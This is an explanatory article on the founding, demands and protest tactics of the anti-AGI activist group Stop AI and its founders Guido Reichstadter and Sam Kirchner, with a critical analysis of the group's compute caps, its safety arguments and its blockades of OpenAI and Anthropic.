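# Guido Reichstadter, Sam Kirchner and the founding of Stop AI

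## How Reichstadter and Kirchner came to found Stop AI

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner launched it in 2024 after splitting from Pause AI, an older protest movement, over whether protesters should break the law. Its members became known for blocking the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and for going to jail and to court over it. Both founders were no longer in the group by the end of 2025, according to a Stop AI statement reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

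Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds all human intelligence. Stop AI defines AGI rather strictly. In a press release of 24 July 2025, Stop AI (2025) equated AGI with "smarter-than-human AI" and cited OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its members have used AGI and ASI almost interchangeably when describing what they oppose.

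Civil disobedience means openly and nonviolently breaking a law in protest and accepting arrest for it. Activists often mention it alongside "direct action", a broader term for obstructing the thing one objects to instead of petitioning someone else to stop it. Direct action can be legal, but the quarrel that led to the founding of Stop AI was about the illegal kind.

### Reichstadter's protests before AI

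Reichstadter was an activist for other causes before he turned to AI. He had a degree in physics and mathematics and had spent about 20 years in the jewellery trade in Florida. In April 2022 he went on hunger strike for 14 days to demand that the mayor of Miami-Dade County, Daniella Levine Cava, declare a climate emergency, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025).

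Two months later, on 24 June 2022, the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that had protected a right to abortion nationwide. Reichstadter had already worked with the campaign Rise Up 4 Abortion Rights, and police had arrested him once for attaching himself to the barricades around the court. That morning he climbed an arch of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington and stayed there for 28 hours. DCist (2022) reported that he began shortly after the ruling, but he told Dawson, in *Father atop a DC bridge*, that he had climbed up at 9.30 and heard the decision from the top. The protest closed the bridge, which carries up to 77,000 commuters a day, and police arrested him when he came down.

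He streamed from his phone for hours to an audience that reached the tens of thousands. Much of what he told them was about how to protest. He wanted crowds to occupy the streets of Washington, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, rather than hold signs for an afternoon and go home, and to bring government and the economy to a peaceful halt. "This is what gives you a bargaining position," he said. DCist noted complaints about the traffic from people who perhaps agreed with him about abortion.

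He also said that once out of jail he would start forming an organisation "dedicated to highly disruptive, outrageous, nonviolent, illegal, civil disobedience and direct action", with the aim of restoring abortion rights. Reichstadter was already planning the kind of group that Stop AI became, two years before it existed and before he had settled on AI as its subject.

He explained how AI became that subject to Morgan (2026), who profiled him for the magazine UnHerd. He told her that he first thought very powerful AI could do people serious harm while he was in college, and that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 made the fear concrete. He thinks such systems could become powerful enough to control the world without being conscious. His protests in the spring and summer of 2022 were about other things, so only his own account supports the claim that he worried about AI in college. ChatGPT came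 out at the end of November that year, after those protests, which fits the order of events he describes.

Reichstadter's cause has changed, but he has given similar reasons for acting. On the bridge he said he was there for his daughter. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview recorded during his fast outside the AI company Anthropic in September 2025, he said he could not live with himself unless he did everything in his power to secure a world for his children.

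### Kirchner and No AGI

Kirchner was the younger of the two by almost twenty years. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, described him as a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student from Seattle. Before Stop AI he campaigned under the name "No AGI". It is hard to tell how much of a group this was. VentureBeat, which interviewed him in February 2024, presented him as the founder of a political group. PauseAI US, the American organisation that worked with him, later wrote that he ran social media accounts and protests under the name. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traced Stop AI back to an informal hashtag, and none of the three sources named a second member.

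Kirchner told VentureBeat at the time that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place" and that researchers should look instead at things like whole brain emulation. This still hypothetical technology would copy a human brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as the original did. Kirchner liked the idea because it "keeps human thought at the forefront of intelligence". He did not spell out his reasoning, but presumably he meant that an emulated mind would still be human, and so would its discoveries.

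So Kirchner objected to thinking machines that would push human minds aside, not to all powerful ones. In the same interview he said AGI posed a "psychological threat" because if it did everything for everyone, people would no longer need jobs, and many would lose the meaning they draw from work. In a Stop AI press release later in 2024, which WIRED quoted, he said life would be "not worth living" if AI took over people's jobs and made the scientific discoveries.

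Someone who fears that AGI will leave people with nothing worth doing cannot accept even a safe and obedient AGI, because it would have that effect too, perhaps more surely. Kirchner therefore had grounds for a permanent ban that did not depend on any estimate of the risk of extinction, whereas someone who feared only that AGI would kill people could, in principle, accept one that was reliably safe. He did come to put extinction first, calling it "our primary concern" in a later interview quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a critical article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt.

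### Pause AI and the protest of February 2024

The two men met through the Pause AI movement, which was then less than a year old. It asks for a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded Pause AI in Utrecht in May 2023. He took the idea from an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Pause AI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and grew into a network of local groups. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and previously worked on wild animal welfare.

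PauseAI US said in a public statement in November 2025 that its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Its organisers consult the authorities and any on-site security staff when planning protests. They check the signs and reject some, for instance if a picture of blood might seem to hint at violence. One volunteer is responsible for making sure nobody blocks the pavement. Morgan noted that Pause AI's international code of conduct also requires compliance with the law.

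Such rules are partly meant to protect a group's reputation. Elmore told Goldman that Pause AI vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that nobody associates it with extreme views. She was traveling to Washington that week for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, work she described as "democratic change through democratic means". Arrests could make members of Congress less willing to meet with a group like hers. Reichstadter argued in his speech from the bridge that people in power have no reason to bargain if a protest inconveniences nobody. Both sides were guessing about what moves governments and companies, and in early 2024 neither had much of a record on AI to support its view.

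For a while the difference did not prevent cooperation. On the evening of 12 February 2024, dozens of people protested outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco as staff were leaving work. Pause AI and No AGI had called the protest jointly, though PauseAI US says that it did most of the organising and that the event followed its rules. The protest was prompted by OpenAI's removal, a month earlier, of a ban on military uses of its products from its usage policy. Within days of that change, news came out that the company had taken on the Pentagon as a client. The protesters demanded that OpenAI end that relationship and pleaded with its engineers to stop working on advanced AI.

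Elmore and Kirchner posed for a photograph together in front of the building, and VentureBeat asked both what they wanted. Elmore wanted a global, indefinite pause on AGI development until it was safe, while Kirchner wanted nobody to ever build it. VentureBeat's report does not mention Reichstadter.

### The break

Reichstadter met Kirchner through Pause AI, Morgan wrote, and the two apparently bonded over using civil resistance to draw attention to the risks of superintelligent AI. Pause AI would not permit civil resistance. Accounts of what happened next differ somewhat.

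Elmore gave the bluntest account, telling Goldman in April 2026, "I kicked them out." She explained that the founders had pushed for civil disobedience that would involve breaking the law. PauseAI US had put it more mildly in its November 2025 statement. It said that its leadership "did not allow" Kirchner and Reichstadter to take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and obstructing people on their way out, and that Stop AI was founded because of this refusal. It did not mention an expulsion.

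According to Morgan's profile, Reichstadter and Kirchner discovered that they both believed in tactics their movement forbids, and then founded Stop AI. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, Reichstadter instead emphasized a difference over the goal. He said that Stop AI's "core founding principle" was that superintelligence is too dangerous ever to build, whereas Pause AI holds that nobody should build it until they can do so safely.

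These versions can mostly be reconciled. Elmore may well have refused first and expelled the pair when they persisted, and they could easily remember this as leaving to do what they thought necessary. The disagreement over goals was real, but it doesn't explain the timing well. Elmore and Kirchner had organised a protest together despite it, and had stated their opposite positions to the same publication there. Elmore, her organisation and Morgan all say that lawbreaking was what PauseAI US could not accept.

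The tone of these accounts calls for some caution because they were all given later. PauseAI US issued its statement just after an alleged threat by Kirchner against OpenAI's staff, and Elmore spoke to Goldman days after an attempted firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On both occasions she and her colleagues had good reason to stress their distance from Stop AI. Kirchner's tone in 2024 itself was much friendlier. In the press release WIRED quoted, he said that people in the AI world might find Pause AI radical but that the general public did not, "and neither is stopping AGI development altogether". He seems to have wanted some of Pause AI's respectability for his own, more drastic demand.

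The founders modeled their methods on those of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, two British climate groups whose members deliberately risk arrest. Reichstadter was already familiar with this kind of protest, having gone on a hunger strike over climate change.

### When the group began, and who founded it

Reichstadter moved from Miami to Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco, to join the campaign. Morgan dated his arrival in San Francisco to 2024, after he had met Kirchner, and Weiss-Blatt also put the move at around 2024. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) gave 2022. The later date is more likely, because in late June 2022 Reichstadter still lived in Miami and was protesting about abortion in Washington. To move because of AI that year, he would have had to do so within about a month after ChatGPT's release. KQED reported that Kirchner moved from Seattle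 to found Stop AI in the Bay Area in 2024, though the February protest shows that he was already active in San Francisco as No AGI.

The month Stop AI was founded is uncertain because Goldman and Transformer give only the year. Kirchner was still speaking for No AGI on 12 February 2024, and the earliest action in Weiss-Blatt's chronology of Stop AI is a blockade of the road in front of OpenAI on 12 September, so the group must have formed between those dates.

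Sources differ on the number of founders. Goldman and Transformer both name two, as did Stop AI (2025) in a press release of 16 April 2025, which named Kirchner and Reichstadter as co-founders. In its release of 24 July, the group added a third, Derek Allen. Allen was already involved before the April release, since police had arrested him at OpenAI's doors in February 2025. He may have been there from the start, or the group may have given him the title later in recognition of his work. Neither release names Remmelt Ellen as a co-founder, although he was calling Kirchner and Reichstadter his "co-organizers" in October 2024.

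## What Stop AI wants banned, and its argument for a permanent ban

Stop AI set out its demands in the *Stop AI Proposal*, which its members wrote in August 2024 and edited in February 2025. The group asks governments to permanently ban "smarter-than-human AI", but much of the AI it wants to ban is considerably less capable. Governments would make companies stop all work on general-purpose models and destroy existing ones, and would never allow new ones. The proposal counts a model as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

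Stop AI chose GPT-4's level for the ban because GPT-4 could do tasks that nobody had specifically programmed it to do, not because it was smarter than people. The proposal quotes Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, comparing it to a smart high-school student. But Stop AI thinks a system with that ability could in principle learn to do AI research. That would start recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and the group expects RSI to lead quickly to ASI. It compares the moment when AI can invent new AI better than the best human expert to the edge of a cliff, and it wants to ban models at GPT-4's level to keep everyone some distance from that edge.

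Companies that only develop such models would have to disband, and other companies would have to close the divisions that develop them. OpenAI would presumably cease to exist, while Google would lose only part of its business. Governments would track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and cut off any company that tried to build a general-purpose model. More conventional proposals also include hardware tracking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, relies on tracking AI chips to verify limits on the scale of training.

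Stop AI also wants a new US federal agency to protect people from AI. Its members could not benefit from AI's development, and they would need an expert understanding of the technology so that government no longer depends on companies to explain their own work. The group considers it most important that members believe nobody can ever solve the problem of controlling an AGI or ASI, because it thinks anyone who believed otherwise would fail to enforce a permanent ban. That may be true, but the agency would struggle to discover if this belief was wrong, because any member persuaded by new evidence would no longer qualify. Sanders and Casar, two members of Congress, also call for a new federal regulator in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their regulator would write rules and review models, and advanced development would stop until it had begun to do so.

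The remaining demands mostly concern harm AI already does. Stop AI wants a complete ban on AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and the destruction of all existing material of this kind. It cites forged videos of politicians, sexual images of children and of people who never consented, scams, and the use of artists' and writers' work without permission. "You don't even know if this proposal is AI-generated or not," the group warns. It would also ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and censorship, the open-source release of large models, and uses where biased training data makes AI do more harm than good, such as judging insurance claims. Members of a profession could vote to keep an AI tool out of their work to protect their jobs.

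Many people who don't fear extinction share these complaints, but the ban on generated media goes well beyond them. Machine translation and automatic captions for deaf viewers are also AI-generated text. A government could outlaw forged videos without banning either.

### The two compute caps

Officials would find it hard to judge whether a model is "as capable as GPT-4", so Stop AI also proposes limits that they could calculate. A compute cap legally limits how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps such as multiplications, anyone may use to train a model. Both proposed caps apply only to artificial neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI, which learns by adjusting many internal values called parameters.

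The first cap is 10^25 FLOP, which Stop AI chose because training GPT-4 took about that much computation. Governments would immediately destroy any network above the cap and forbid new ones. *Close the Gates* (2023), an essay against building superhuman general-purpose AI, estimates that about the same amount is enough to perform well across a wide range of basic intellectual tasks, including reasoning. The cap's main weakness, which Stop AI acknowledges, is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed cap would allow ever more capable models.

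To get ahead of this, the group proposes a second cap of 10^12 FLOP, ten trillion times lower. It wants governments to phase out everything above that cap "slowly" to prevent infrastructure from collapsing. It adds in the same sentence that a swift phase-out would be better than a slow one, because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

The second cap seems to rest on a mistake. Stop AI describes 10^12 FLOP as "1 teraFLOP" and says this is similar in power to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 "with 80 teraFLOPs". But Watson's 80 teraFLOPS was a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, whereas a cap on training limits the total number of operations. At Watson's speed, a computer would perform 10^12 operations in 0.0125 seconds and 10^25 in about 4,000 years.

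A small example gives an idea of what the lower cap would allow. Training a simple network takes about six operations per parameter for each example it sees: two to calculate the network's answer (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. The total is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × examples.

Students often begin with a network that recognises handwritten digits. If a student trains a network with 100,000 parameters on 60,000 images, going through the whole set 10 times, that makes 600,000 examples. The training uses 6 × 100,000 × 600,000 = 3.6 × 10^11 FLOP, about a third of the cap. Going through the images 30 times would use 1.08 × 10^12 FLOP, which would exceed the cap and be illegal.

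Stop AI says the lower cap would still allow "some innovation of domain-specific AI tools", but it would not allow much. A network with 10 million parameters, trained to spot tumours with 10 passes over 100,000 scans, would need about 6 × 10^13 FLOP, 60 times the cap. A language model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, would reach the cap after reading about 170 words or pieces of words.

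The group may have intended a higher cap. If it wanted to permit whatever a machine like Watson could train by running continuously for a year, the cap should have been about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 2.5 billion times the number in the proposal and about 4,000 times below the first cap. It would fit the stated purpose much better, since it would leave room for specialised tools while ruling out anything that took as much computing as GPT-4.

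Stop AI answers the question "Does Stop AI want to ban all AI?" with "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." This may well be sincere, but as written, the lower cap would end nearly all useful work with neural networks, and the ban on generated media would prohibit some of the rest. Older software also called AI, such as chess programs that search through moves by fixed rules, would mostly still be allowed.

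### The argument from unprovable safety

Campaigners who want a halt usually attach a condition for ending it. Pause AI West of England, a regional branch of the movement that Reichstadter and Kirchner left, wants a pause on the most powerful systems "until they can be shown to be safe and under meaningful control". *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, includes a declaration calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Stop AI thinks nobody can ever meet the safety condition.

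Stop AI argues, roughly, that an AGI might come to want something that leads to human extinction, just as humans have caused the extinction of many less intelligent species. It says an experiment can show only how a system behaves while the experiment runs, so none can prove that an AGI will stay safe forever. Without such proof, the group argues, it makes no sense to build one even to cure cancer or fix climate change, so nobody ever should.

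If no one can prove AGI safe forever, a pause that lasted until someone did would never end. The difference between a pause and a permanent ban would then be smaller than it appears from the two groups' quarrel. Pause AI can avoid this conclusion only by accepting a weaker kind of evidence than proof.

People accept weaker evidence all the time. Regulators approve a vaccine after trials on thousands of volunteers, knowing that a rare or late side effect could still turn up, and people build dams without proof that they will hold forever. Stop AI could reply that people can build a better dam after one fails, whereas extinction is final. That is a good reason to ask far more of AGI than of a dam, but not to set a standard that nothing could meet.

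The standard is also a problem for the ban, because nobody can prove that people would be safe forever without AGI, given pandemics and nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks AGI would reduce those dangers has to weigh them against the risks of AGI, which Stop AI's demand for proof does not allow. The group's own lower cap does not meet the standard either, since the group says only that the cap would keep a safe distance from general-purpose tools "at least for a little while".

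If safety instead comes in degrees, and an AGI carried a 0.1% risk of causing extinction each year, the chance of surviving n years would be 0.999^n, which is about 37% after 1,000 years and 1% after 4,600. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes extinction nearly certain over a long enough period. But if people got better at controlling the system and the yearly risk halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%. The total risk therefore depends heavily on whether the yearly risk persists or shrinks, and the impossibility of proving safety by experiment doesn't settle which will happen.

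Remmelt Ellen, one of Stop AI's organisers in 2024, did offer reasons to think it would persist. He argued that complex machinery always fails eventually in contact with the world, and that any control system is fundamentally limited in how well it can prevent this. He also thought that artificial hardware works well in conditions that would kill people. In his view, components that got more of what they needed would spread and gradually make the world uninhabitable for humans, whatever the AGI's goals. If he is right, a permanent ban makes sense. But his argument is much more ambitious than the one in the proposal, and it needs a good explanation of why an AGI capable of running the world could not control its own hardware.

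Without an argument like Ellen's, the safety argument supports a ban only for as long as the risk remains too high, which is roughly what Pause AI wants. One could still defend a permanent ban on practical grounds. Companies with a lot of money at stake would press governments to declare AGI safe too early, and they would have less to lobby for if the ban had no provision for lifting it.

Stop AI also kept Kirchner's objection from his No AGI days that even a safe AGI would push human minds aside and leave many people without a purpose. This objection supports a permanent ban more directly than the argument about experiments does, but only for people who share the value behind it. It also makes the matter sound less urgent.

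Stop AI argues that the situation is an emergency because AGI could be close. It quotes forecasts to that effect by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others, and admits that they may be wrong. If five years pass without AGI, it says, "then that is fine", but if AGI is a year or two away, anyone who waits will have waited too long. This argument supports acting early but has no bearing on how long a ban should last.

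### The dispute over near-certain extinction

In October 2024, when Stop AI announced a sit-in at OpenAI's gate, it put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction at more than 99%. Its stated reason was again that nobody could prove an AGI would never want something fatal to people. This doesn't follow, because an event can be unlikely even if nobody can prove it will never happen, such as a new neighbour committing a murder.

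Some readers who were themselves worried about AI found the announcement embarrassing. One told the group that the figure would hurt its cause because people would focus on it, check it, and find that only a small fringe believed it, even among those concerned about AI risk. This reader added that climate protesters could at least cite a large body of scientific work, whereas Stop AI was putting its own opinion above the experts'. Another reader doubted that this mattered much, arguing that Extinction Rebellion had also gone further than most scientists would and had become well known anyway.

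The organisers' side thanked the critic and broadly accepted the advice about how to write such texts. Ellen stood by the figure, but conceded that the announcement had skipped several steps and supplied the long-run argument described above. He also criticised the announcement's claim that experts put the risk at 14 to 30%. He pointed out that the two numbers came from different surveys and were different kinds of average, and that the second survey was small and probably attracted people who were already worried. He thought it made no sense to expect AGI within a year. Ellen's 99% was a claim about the very long run, while the announcement gave the impression that a catastrophe might begin within months.

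Stop AI's later statements were less exact. The version of the proposal edited in February 2025 gives no percentage and says that AI companies admit "a real chance" of extinction, but it also says that continued development in China "is going to cause our extinction". Kirchner was more careful in May 2025. *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence* (Campbell, 2025) quotes him as saying, "If we lose control of it, it will very likely cause human extinction." Many more experts could agree with that sentence, because it leaves open how likely people are to lose control.

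### Public opinion and China

Stop AI claims that most Americans want AI development to stop. It relies on 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, in which 82% of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, 72% wanted development to slow down and 63% said regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence.

These large majorities support something milder than the proposal, such as slowing AI down rather than stopping it. Someone who wants regulators to prevent superintelligence may be happy to keep using a chatbot, and the questions Stop AI cites were not about destroying GPT-4 or banning AI-generated text. Ellen was also sceptical about the 63%. He noted that answering a poll takes little commitment and that the result depends on how the pollster frames the question, and he expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly about the matter.

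Critics object that Chinese companies would carry on despite an American ban. Stop AI replies with a finding from the same polls, that 67% of Americans wanted to restrict how powerful models can become even at the risk of American companies falling behind China. It also argues that because the leading companies are in the United States, protesters have to stop them there first. The group would then turn to China and Russia, where it believes people do not want to be killed by AGI or ruled by a dictatorship that uses it. If their governments would not listen, Stop AI would help the people resist peacefully. "We should be prepared to die in that peaceful resistance," it writes. At the time it was still trying to find contacts in either country.

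The plan is brave, but it leaves a dangerous gap. By the group's own reasoning, an AGI built in China would kill Americans too, so an American ban would only delay the danger until protest succeeded under governments that tolerate very little of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts training, with inspections because neither trusts the other. People could keep using current AI.

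A better argument for going first than Stop AI's is that stopping American work would also slow Chinese developers if they depend partly on American discoveries, though nobody knows by how much. Ban RSI's *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7*, a campaign page from late 2026, points out that China can easily steal American progress, and cites a small startup that needed only 12 hours to break into Anthropic's internal messages.

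### From AGI to superintelligence and RSI

The wording of Stop AI's central demand has changed over the years. In the proposal, it is a ban on AGI. In May 2025 Kirchner told Campbell that the group's "primary demand" was to ban both AGI and ASI. In July, in an appeal reproduced in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, Stop AI again mentioned only AGI, and demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI and any other company building it. In its November 2025 public statement on Kirchner's expulsion, Stop AI gave its goal as "a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence" and added, "We will NEVER pause." UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) described the goal in February 2026 as a permanent and binding international ban that again included AGI.

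Stop AI's change from a ban on AGI to a ban on superintelligence may not narrow its demand much, because people define superintelligence in different ways. Sanders and Casar apply "artificial superintelligence" to any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is what most people mean by AGI. Stop AI has never used the two terms very consistently. The move from demands on the US government to a global ban is a more definite change, and it at least takes the problem of other countries into account.

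On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported that they called for a ban on RSI. It also reported that police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, while Stop AI demonstrators stayed on with signs. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that only some of the protesters called for the ban. The slogan belonged to the Ban RSI campaign, so Stop AI's members may have marched under it without giving up their own demand. Calls to restrict RSI had been spreading for some time, and in September, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) had urged governments to limit it.

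Stop AI had already set its limit at GPT-4 because of RSI. The Ban RSI campaign would instead forbid large companies to use any AI more powerful than the models of late 2026 for AI research, except for safety work that clearly doesn't make AI more powerful. Companies could keep using current models in their research, and progress could continue at its "current brisk pace". The campaign would prefer a full, coordinated pause, but regards this as the least that companies should do.

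Current models are far more capable than GPT-4. When Stop AI edited its proposal in February 2025, it cited a ranking of OpenAI's o3 model as the 175th best programmer in the world. By the end of 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and anyone can download models that easily exceed GPT-4. Governments that adopted Stop AI's demand would have to withdraw every leading AI model from use and find the copies on private computers, whereas Ban RSI's demand would leave all of these models running.

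## Blockades, arrests and trials

Stop AI is a small group with little to offer a government in return for banning AGI, so it tries to obstruct AI companies' work and make its warnings hard to ignore. A few members sit in front of a company's entrance and refuse to leave. Police arrest them, and after their release they do it again, until a court keeps them in jail or tries them. Reporters cover the arrests and the trial. In court, the defendants argue that they broke the law to prevent a much greater harm. If a jury agrees, the group hopes to continue its blockades without punishment. It also hopes that people who hear its warnings will join until there are enough of them to force a ban.

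### A few people or twelve million

Stop AI gives two different accounts of how this would end AI development. It writes in its proposal that it could stop AGI "very easily" if a small group repeatedly barricaded the entrances of AI companies' offices and data centres. It also writes that it plans to bring 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, using civil disobedience to spread the word. In the United States, that is about 12 million of roughly 342 million people, who would not be needed if a small group's barricades were enough.

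Barricades alone are unlikely to be enough. If protesters closed its office for one day a month, a company would lose about 5% of its working days, and many of its staff could work from home on those days. Training would continue in distant data centres. A permanent blockade would need far more volunteers than Stop AI has. Keeping ten people at one door every day would take about 80 volunteers if each spent a week in jail afterwards. Courts would probably also punish repeat offenders more harshly.

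Remmelt Ellen expected less of the blockades. He thought that a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention to it, but that stopping AI would then take many communities acting together to restrict the data, labour and hardware that companies depend on. On this view a blockade is mainly publicity, which can backfire. Tactics that raise awareness also tend to reduce popular support, a problem psychologists call the "activist's dilemma". In one experiment, participants read about a fictional animal rights group that either marched peacefully or did things like breaking into a testing facility. Sitting in front of a door is much milder than a break-in, so the effect may be smaller for Stop AI. But Stop AI hopes for 12 million supporters, so it has more reason to worry about losing popular support than a group that only wants to block a door.

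### What the 3.5% rule measured

The 3.5% figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying power or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as successful only if it fully achieved its goal and had clearly contributed to the outcome. By that standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

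In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth added that no campaign in the data had failed after gaining the active participation of 3.5% of the population. Stop AI cites this talk for both the threshold and the claim that nonviolence is about twice as effective as violence. It applies the claim about nonviolence to "high level political demands" in general, but Chenoweth and Stephan did not study campaigns for new laws or against companies.

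Stop AI tries to close this gap by calling the US government tyrannical, arguing that it refuses to protect people from AI. The group also says that it would prefer friendly relations with governments, and that it mentions the 3.5% figure only to show how powerful peaceful protest can be. That is a more modest use of the research, but Stop AI then treats 3.5% as its target and says that reaching it would stop AI development.

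Chenoweth has since warned against using the number this way. In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth wrote that the rule describes past movements and doesn't guarantee anything about future ones. The paper reported at least one clear exception, the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011, which failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. But most nonviolent campaigns that succeeded never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth thought that momentum, organisation and good leadership probably mattered as much as numbers, and often preceded them. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. According to Chenoweth, fewer than 34% of those that ended in the decade after 2010 succeeded, compared with about 8% of violent ones.

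A movement that gets 3.5% of a country onto the streets usually also has the sympathy of many more people who stay at home, including some of the soldiers and officials the government relies on. Their refusal to obey, rather than the protest itself, may be what brings the government down. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be engineers who stop working. KQED reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, joined the protest outside the company in November 2026. He had resigned publicly in September, accusing AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". Nothing suggests that a blockade persuaded him, but a few hundred resignations like his could hurt a company more than a protest outside its offices.

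Stop AI is very far from the threshold of 12 million people. The November protest drew a little over 100, not all of them supporters of the group. A movement of 100 people that doubled every year would need about 17 years to reach 12 million. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's lead organisers, told KQED in 2025 that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. To reach the threshold within three years, the movement would have to double about every two months.

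### Just Stop Oil's first demand

Stop AI cites Just Stop Oil, the British climate group whose methods it copied, as evidence that blockades work without millions of people. It says Just Stop Oil used roadblocks and barricades to pressure Parliament into issuing no new oil and gas licences, with far less than 1% of the population taking part.

Just Stop Oil began its protests in 2022, demanding an end to new oil and gas projects. The policy changed through an election, when Labour, which had promised to issue no new licences, took office in July 2024. The Conservative government that the protesters had been disrupting had not given in to the demand and had kept supporting new drilling. In September 2023, well over a year into the protests, it approved Rosebank, a North Sea project that Just Stop Oil (2026) put at 500 million barrels of oil equivalent.

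The protests may still have helped by keeping the subject in the news while Labour was deciding its policy, but Labour also had other reasons. Larger environmental organisations wanted the same policy, and the International Energy Agency had said in 2021 that a path to net zero emissions left no room for new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, had publicly criticised Just Stop Oil's tactics. It is hard to know whether he would have chosen differently without the protests, and Stop AI offers no evidence that he would have.

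Even if the blockades deserve all the credit, they achieved much less than Stop AI wants. Labour promised to leave existing licences in place, so companies could keep producing oil from fields they already had. A comparable AI policy would forbid new models and leave current ones running, but Stop AI wants governments to destroy those too.

### The blockades of OpenAI and Anthropic

In Stop AI's first actions, its members blocked the road in front of an OpenAI building on 12 September 2024 and the entrance of another OpenAI office on 24 September. The group then announced a sit-in at the same entrance for 21 October, saying that its members expected to be arrested and would return after their release. The sit-in went ahead, and Stop AI later said that Kirchner and Reichstadter would go on trial on 6 January 2025 for all three actions, though it expected a delay. Nearly a year after that date,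 they were still awaiting trial.

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained shut the front door of OpenAI's headquarters. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would "put our bodies on the line". Reichstadter, who locked the chain, said they had "the right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat. He, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of the door. OpenAI called the police, who told the group that they were on private property and could continue on the public pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, and officers detained several of them and cut the chain.

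*Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) described the 22 February protest as an attempt to keep employees from going to work. The offices were closed because it was a Saturday, so the protest is unlikely to have delayed any AI research. It led to photographs, arrests and eventually a trial, which suggests that the group was already relying more on publicity than on obstruction.

Reichstadter was next arrested at OpenAI on 4 December 2025, the day before his trial was due to begin. A judge had ordered him to stay away from the premises, but he had announced on X the day before his arrest that he would continue to protest there. Police booked him into the county jail for allegedly violating the order, and he was still held without bond the next day. The episode exposed a weakness in the plan of returning after each arrest, because repeated arrests lead to longer detentions and a group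 with only a few people willing to go to jail soon runs out of them.

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Reichstadter was again one of four people arrested for blocking a company's front doors. The crowd had shrunk a lot by 2.30 pm, when Pho saw the four in handcuffs. Those who remained chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one of them away, and police then lined up in front of the entrance. A police lieutenant said the four would each get a ticket and a court date and then be released. The blockade did not stop the sale of shares. The protesters wanted to remind the public that Anthropic itself had warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

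A few people outside the group have encouraged such actions. At a Stop AI press conference in 2026, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, called for immediate nonviolent direct action. Most people who worry about AI seem to be more hesitant. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Some no doubt share Pause AI's objection to illegal protest, and others may doubt that an arrest would achieve enough to be worth it.

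Peaceful blockades also risk being associated with violence. In April 2026, a man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home also tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Stop AI condemned the violence and said he had never been a member. But Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI meet the anti AI groups facing questions* (2026) reported that the attack renewed scrutiny of the group's earlier actions at OpenAI.

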